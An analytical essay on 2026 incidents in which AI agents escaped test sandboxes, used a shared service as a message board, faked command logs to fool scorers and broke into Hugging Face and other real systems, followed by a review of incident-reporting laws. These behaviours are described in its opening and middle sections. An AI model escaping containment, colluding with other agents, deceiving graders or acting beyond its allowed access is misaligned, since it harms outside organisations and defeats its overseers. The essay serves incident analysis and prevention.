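The agent at PocketOS used a stray access token to get out of its staging copy. In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of an environment that should have had no internet connection. Over three days, without being told to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

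### Two months of warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox, cut off from the internet and from the other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied it. Many sandboxes used this service with the same login.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs of trouble came during training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. The agent kept trying and attempted, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through the software service. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board.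 By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service. At about the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections, but the work continued.

On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service on 26 June, but responders learned this only after the agents' heavy use had taken it offline, late on 4 July.

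On 5 July OpenAI took the service offline. It rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and told the supplier about the flaw. Security tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see what it meant, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

Agents regained internet access within about a day and soon had a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed, and it posted them on the board. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server units behind Hugging Face's dataset service and copied four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half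 days. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time about agents attacking its internal systems. Responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI stopped the tests and told the public on 21 July.

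OpenAI has since deployed monitors that read the reasoning its agents write as they work. The company says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That may be true, but another monitor had alerted its staff two weeks before. The failure was visible on 27 June, and people who understood much of it decided to continue.

The tests had an unusually good safe state, because stopping a test mainly delays a result and does not strand passengers or cut off anyone's heating. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to alarms. If the rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had classed the alert as serious, the run would have stopped, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

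Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, as the makers of the Therac-25 did more than once, but the agents found another.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents wrote and did.

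About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI's figures support this. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

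Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer and reject it if they had cheated. Instead of simply submitting the answers, they tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR concludes that this, more than stealing answers, was their main motive for attacking Hugging Face. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

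OpenAI and The Decoder both describe the aim as finding the solutions. The difference from METR's account hardly matters to Hugging Face, but it matters for prevention. If METR is right, storing the answers more securely would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The agents also tried to falsify their own records. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says that more than 96 of the transcripts contained a faked result, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators saw were small trials that were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI keeps other logs that the agents could not reach. It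 would be useful to know whether it does, because investigators of any agent incident depend on such logs.

The investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. It excluded the message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgment calls during editing, but it stands by its findings.

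More than a thousand very long transcripts were too many for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself calls often unreliable. According to a reader in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, these agents were mostly GPT-5.6, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case that the reader quotes from the full report, the analysing agent did not make clear that another agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate. Even without intent, if a model excuses the same conduct as the model it is checking, the check is exposed to a common-cause failure, because the same flaw affects both models.

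Another reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, and asked for the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. That goes too far as a judgment of the findings, since the report rests on unedited transcripts and contains much that embarrasses OpenAI. But the comparison is useful because the largest gap is in outside evidence about OpenAI's decisions. Outsiders have studied why the agents attacked, but almost everything known about the decisions to let the test continue on 27 June and to resume on 7 July comes from OpenAI's own account.

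### Tests left connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own transcripts. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had not needed to escape, because an outside company had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no connection.

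Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

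In every case the model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
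- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the test, and stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it found no way to abort its task.

An agent that can neither finish a task nor abandon it has no safe state. Many of OpenAI's agents were in a similar position, with impossible tasks and a lot of time to work on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells outside testers to confirm beforehand that each task can be solved. Letting an agent report that a task seems impossible, and counting that as an acceptable result, would also help.

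Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. When the set-up was wrong, nothing else stopped the model, and nobody noticed the January incident for about seven months. The company now checks that the sandbox is sealed, and a monitor blocks attempts to leave it and ends the task. METR is also investigating these cases, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

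Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet in a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July and reported on 4 August. In this test, the testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic, the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, as in the other cases.

Google and Meta also reported cases. Nobody has a reliable count, but Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

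### An isolation failure or something new?

One well-supported view of these events is that testers failed to seal their test environments, an old problem with old remedies. OpenAI had many sandboxes share a login and a service, and its staff did not act on a confirmed alarm. Cybersecurity experts told Johnson that the companies' test environments lacked basic technical controls and outside monitoring. Knight Capital's 2011 loss from leftover test data involved no AI. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents.

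But failed isolation cannot explain the British case, because the testers meant the model to be online, and it only partly explains the others. If somebody mistakenly connects an ordinary test program to the internet, the program runs its script and stops, without searching for a company to break into.

On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that judgment and says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the model wrote about its own beliefs. To test those beliefs, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the episode and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it attacked at about the same rate. It stopped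 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence but had not done the earlier work, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic concludes that the model tended to interpret evidence in ways that let it continue, and was reckless in pursuing its task. In a simulated version of the episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure is weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

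This tendency also weakens one of the remedies, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. When Anthropic tried out new monitors of this kind, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the targets were simulated. Any monitor that relies on the agent's account can repeat the agent's mistakes. A rule that blocks all internet connections avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the agent wrote.

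The number of agents matters as well. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose there were 20,000, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86 per cent.

On average, only two would get out. A message board changes this because all the agents can use what one discovers. OpenAI had designed the runs as thousands of separate experiments, but they became what Perrow would have called tightly coupled. In one of the training runs behind the main model, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on.

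Both views are partly right. Weak isolation let the agents reach other organisations, and the agents then used that access to attack. For now, isolation is probably the better place to start, because engineers can inspect a network connection, whereas Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. But isolation has to be stronger than what was adequate for a program that might escape by accident, because it now has to contain thousands of agents that search for gaps and share what they find.

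### Why testers switch safeguards off

Companies run these tests to find out what an attacker could do with a model. The models they sell have filters that block requests for help with hacking. Testers turn these filters off because otherwise a low score might mean only that the filters had worked, and the company would not know how much damage the model could do if somebody bypassed them.

A test can be more dangerous than normal use because the model has instructions to hack something, has fewer restraints, and may be an experimental version with less safety training. OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its customers can, and those that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. Anthropic adds that security tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them thousands of times.

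After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI identifies this software as ChatGPT's in one part of its report and as that of its coding agent, Codex, in another.

"Could fall" suggests a favourable case, not an average, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests. The effectiveness of safeguards was also outside METR's remit. If one agent in 50 attacked outside systems under test conditions, a run of 20,000 agents would produce 400 attackers. Even if the hundredfold reduction is real, four would remain, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

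OpenAI's reduction came from changes to the instructions and surrounding software, not from filters. Testers have to remove whatever stops a model from attacking the practice target, but they can presumably still instruct it to leave all other systems alone without distorting the measurement. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now requires this, and asks testers to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact, which are false if someone misconfigures the connection.

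An instruction is still a weak safeguard, since Replit's agent ignored one to observe a code freeze. The safeguards that replace the filters have to be outside the model, in the network and in a monitor that can stop the run.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice for companies that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the government's current term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages, and each applies to something that happened that summer.

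| Stage | Practice | An occasion for it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service and a login |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Anthropic found a January incident in August |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor in a later trial |
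| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Anthropic's first scan missed some transcripts |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym only after the intrusion had ended |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Agents were online again a day after the restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen login details |
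| Report | 9. Notify government | Hugging Face contacted the FBI |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July |

Under the first practice, companies should let agents connect only to approved addresses, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and be able to shut agents down quickly. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. This assumption is the main departure from ordinary test design, and OpenAI's experience justifies it. The second practice includes drills, criteria for judging an event's severity, and a way for outsiders to report that a company's agents have affected them.

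Johnson reports that the agencies also want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart work, once they have been told the risks. At OpenAI on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not have the facts they needed. The agencies warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this because the tests produce too much material for people to read. Combining people, AI and fixed technical limits is the sensible approach, though people can check only a small sample of 481 million transcripts.

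The document defines control incidents and near misses. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

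By these definitions, the failed attempt on 8 May to reach the internet was at least a near miss, and the agents' use of the service as a message board was arguably a control incident well before anyone at Hugging Face was affected. The NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that followed the press release might not count the early messages, which could have given the most warning.

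The definition also excludes an agent that an attacker has tricked, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, because the attacker directed it. This separates failures of control from ordinary hacking, but a company whose servers are under attack cannot tell whether the agent is following anyone's orders, and the agent's operator may need weeks to find out. It therefore makes sense to respond to the attack before deciding how to classify it.

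NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, reports on a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, two days after an agent at OpenAI left the first note asking for a file. NIST plans to update its general guidance on responding to security incidents and to clarify who is responsible for what when one company builds a model and another uses it. The October document leaves a common severity scale for future work, so each company still decides how serious an event must be before it tells anyone.

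## Reporting AI incidents: databases, laws and disputes, 2020 to 2026

Volunteers and researchers were collecting AI incidents from the news years before any law required companies to report them. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which went online in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone and encourages them by ranking contributors on a leaderboard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that searches reputable news outlets for reports of harm.

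*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions behind these collections. The AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system led to actual harm, for example to someone's health or to critical infrastructure. The Waymo cars that drove through closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone would therefore fit the AIID's definition but probably not the OECD's. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for events that could lead to harm.

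Near misses seldom appear in either collection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) noted that the AIID, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. The database's definition allows for near misses, but journalists rarely hear of them.

### Why the counts are not rates

Incident databases built from news reports cannot show how often AI systems cause harm. Suppose people use AI a billion times in one year, 4,000 of those uses go badly wrong, and journalists report 5 per cent of them. The database gains 200 incidents. The next year people use AI two billion times, 5,000 uses go badly wrong, and journalists, now more interested in the subject, report 10 per cent. The database gains 500 incidents. The yearly count has more than doubled, although the rate of harm has fallen from 4 to 2.5 per million uses.

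As with hospital reports, researchers do not know what share of incidents the collections capture. To work that out, they would also have to agree on what counts as one incident. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people, that could be one incident or 1,000, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, some based on the cause of a failure and others on the harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Researchers therefore cannot use it to determine reliably what share of its cases had a particular cause.

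A hospital that plans to buy a transcription program can use incident databases to look up how similar programs have failed elsewhere. But news stories rarely include the logs or exact model version that investigators need, and a failure inside a company appears in a database only if somebody talks about it.

### What the new laws require

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls. If the software gives a heart attack low priority and the caller dies, the company must tell the national authority within 10 days of learning about it. The company must also investigate and correct the problem, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If a dispatcher spots the mistake and sends an ambulance in time, the company does not have to report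 it, because a "serious incident" under the act requires harm.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys, which have their own safety rules. Article 73 should therefore have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

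Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The amendment did not postpone this duty. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, meaning those whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and the same definition of a reportable incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but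 Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | The same, if the model has a link to New York; universities are exempt |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | The same | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The same as California |
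| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury |
| Near misses | No | No | Only deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | The same as California |
| Internal testing | No, only systems on the market | Disputed, because the act exempts research | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | The same as California |
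| Who may read reports | National authorities and the Commission | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to other parts of government | A new state office, which may share them with other government bodies |

The maximum penalties differ greatly. Under the EU act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, reports that New York cut its original maximums by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

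Each of the deadlines starts only once the developer has some knowledge of the incident. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew, so a limit of 15 days from discovery would hardly have shortened it, even if the tip had been a reportable incident.

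New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition should stop a company from extending the deadline by delaying its conclusion, but it does not help if nobody monitors the agents.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

California officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

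- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or copies them out without permission, and a death or injury results. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It lists cyberattacks without human supervision and escapes from the developer's control among the possible causes, but the known damage at Hugging Face was far smaller.
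- The developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or suffers an injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again without known injuries.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the last of these is open to much argument. The law excludes deception only when it occurs in a test meant to provoke it, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it said in July that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That evaluation, ExploitGym, tested hacking, and the agents also faked results in their own records, which looks like deception.

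However, METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the test's scorer, and OpenAI says the tampering did not affect the logs its monitors ultimately receive. It is also unclear how strong the link to catastrophe must be before the episode "demonstrates" a greater risk of one. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so the state had good reason to reconsider the question. The Office of Emergency Services was still defending its position in September.

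The developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and outsiders can hardly check that decision because the reports are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, and he told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong. But OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since also called for a stronger version of SB 53. New York's law has a shorter deadline, but it would have made no difference if the state's officials had read the shared definition as California's did, because the attack would have fallen outside it.

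### The EU's requests for information

GovAI, a research institute that studies how to govern AI, says in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that in its first requests the office asked, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

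Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Any investigation will have to deal with the act's exemption for research. Both companies' agents attacked outside systems during tests, so some lawyers argue that the act does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers may be right, but the exemption was presumably meant to let developers experiment without having to satisfy rules written for products. It makes much less sense when a test damages another company,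 such as Hugging Face, that had not agreed to take part.

### Washington's demand for disclosure

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older rules that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks.

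Whether these laws apply depends on an event's consequences. If an agent behaves alarmingly in a test and nobody loses data or money, its developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone. If an agent breaks into another company and personal data leaks, the duty to notify people may fall on the breached company. A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, but it had not passed when Merken and Scarcella wrote in September.

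In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. No general federal law backs the demand, so compliance seems to depend mainly on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

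Hoefer points out that the task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), while the federal practices published the same month focus on agents that cross a boundary without being told to. The visa applications look like a control incident under those practices. They would not be reportable in California, since they caused no injury and apparently did not involve deceiving the developer.

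### How much should companies report?

Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its best evidence is that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from companies' voluntary statements, victims, outside researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Mission Local adds that OpenAI was not linked to a May incident, in which agents hijacked a German website, until Reuters reported the connection.

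OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared service on 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A short near-miss report about this would have given other developers a reason to check their own shared services. It might have changed little at OpenAI, where some staff already knew and the work continued.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that regulate early may lock in bad rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is supposed to produce that evidence. It did poorly by this standard in its first summer, because it did not require a report on one of the year's most informative incidents.

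One argument for narrow triggers is that broad ones could produce too many reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. If one in 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched had contained a reportable near miss, the company would have had to file about 4,800 reports, and officials would have had to read them. England's hospital reporting system collected millions of forms, far more than anyone could investigate.

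Narrow triggers are also easier to apply. A company can usually tell whether somebody has been hurt, but engineers may reasonably disagree about whether an event created a foreseeable risk of something worse. If misjudging that risk can cost the company $1 million, its lawyers will either report every event or look for reasons not to report any.

These are good objections to treating every near miss like an accident, but a law could set a trigger between the two extremes. For example, it could require a prompt report whenever an agent takes an unauthorised action on a system outside the developer's control, even if the action does no damage, and require only monthly totals of attempts that a safeguard blocked. The prompt-reporting rule would be nearly as easy to apply as one about injuries. It would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the visa applications and the false tip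 in Philadelphia, but not thousands of blocked commands.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use a working definition of incidents that includes near misses. They examine reporting systems in nine cases from safety-critical industries and discuss how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. California already has part of a voluntary channel. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents.

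California may widen its rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports that the governor ordered new safety rules on 18 September. Two months later, a state report recommended more incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state has not yet turned these recommendations into law.

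### Candour, secrecy and lawsuits

Hoefer notes that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew at the time. Engineers at other companies need these details to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them as evidence against the company. A cautious lawyer will therefore want the report to be short and vague.

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection in return for an early, candid report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal in 2024. It also suggested that companies joining a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments while they took part in good faith.

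It is hard to decide how much protection to give companies that report incidents. A narrow safe harbour would keep the report out of court but let a victim prove the same facts from other evidence. A broad one would also waive the penalty, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for pilots who promptly report inadvertent mistakes. Under a broad safe harbour, a developer could have avoided a fine by reporting the first messages between its agents, but Hugging Face could still have claimed damages for the attack.

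The comparison with aviation is imperfect because a pilot who reports a wrong altitude is usually admitting a personal slip, whereas an AI developer decides how much to spend on containment and can benefit from spending too little. If the developer can escape every penalty by filing a report, it has less reason to prevent the next incident. Protection from penalties should also not apply when a developer conceals what happened. Cruise, for example, filed reports that left out the worst part of its collision.

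Protecting individual employees is closer to what aviation does. An engineer who sees a monitor fail may not mind embarrassing the company but may fear losing their job. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, and Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law does not.

Keeping reports confidential is a separate choice from limiting liability. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list other AI developers as recipients. Some secrecy is necessary because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Once the company has fixed it, there is much less reason to withhold the technical lesson.

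California's remedy is a yearly summary without company names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's page for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's first is due a year later. Yearly summaries may be useful to legislators, but they are far too slow to serve as warnings. TWA Flight 514 crashed only six weeks after the near miss at Mount Weather. Few companies build frontier models, so a detailed account may identify the company even without naming it. Officials may therefore leave out the details that other engineers need.

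Companies can warn one another privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. How they use the agreement is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that actionable information should reach the right people in time. That is sensible for an unrepaired flaw, but a private channel between large developers would not have warned a company outside the group, such as Hugging Face.

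### Who checks the company's account?

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither California's law nor the EU's reporting regime requires them. METR and Redwood Research could study the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave them access. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that METR and Redwood's report left open what OpenAI knew and when. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, but a law enforcement inquiry has a different purpose and may make staff less willing to talk.

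Independent investigation seems to be the strongest of GovAI's proposals. It does not depend on the company's judgment of its own conduct, and railways and aviation have long experience with it. It is also expensive, and few people are qualified to do it, which is a reason to investigate only some of the incidents that companies have to report. For example, a regulator could receive a hundred short reports and investigate two of the incidents.

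Investigators also need evidence, so GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must keep. It also recommends better ways to trace an agent to its operator. If OpenAI hadn't come forward, Hugging Face might never have found out whose agents had broken in. Finally, GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, and someone to check that they follow those plans and to share the lessons. Hospitals often skipped these steps.

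### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

Researchers outside a company sometimes find a weakness in an AI model before anyone has used it to do harm. Reporting such a weakness is called flaw disclosure, whereas an incident report covers an event that has already happened, even if it was a near miss. In 2023, a group of researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print fragments of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

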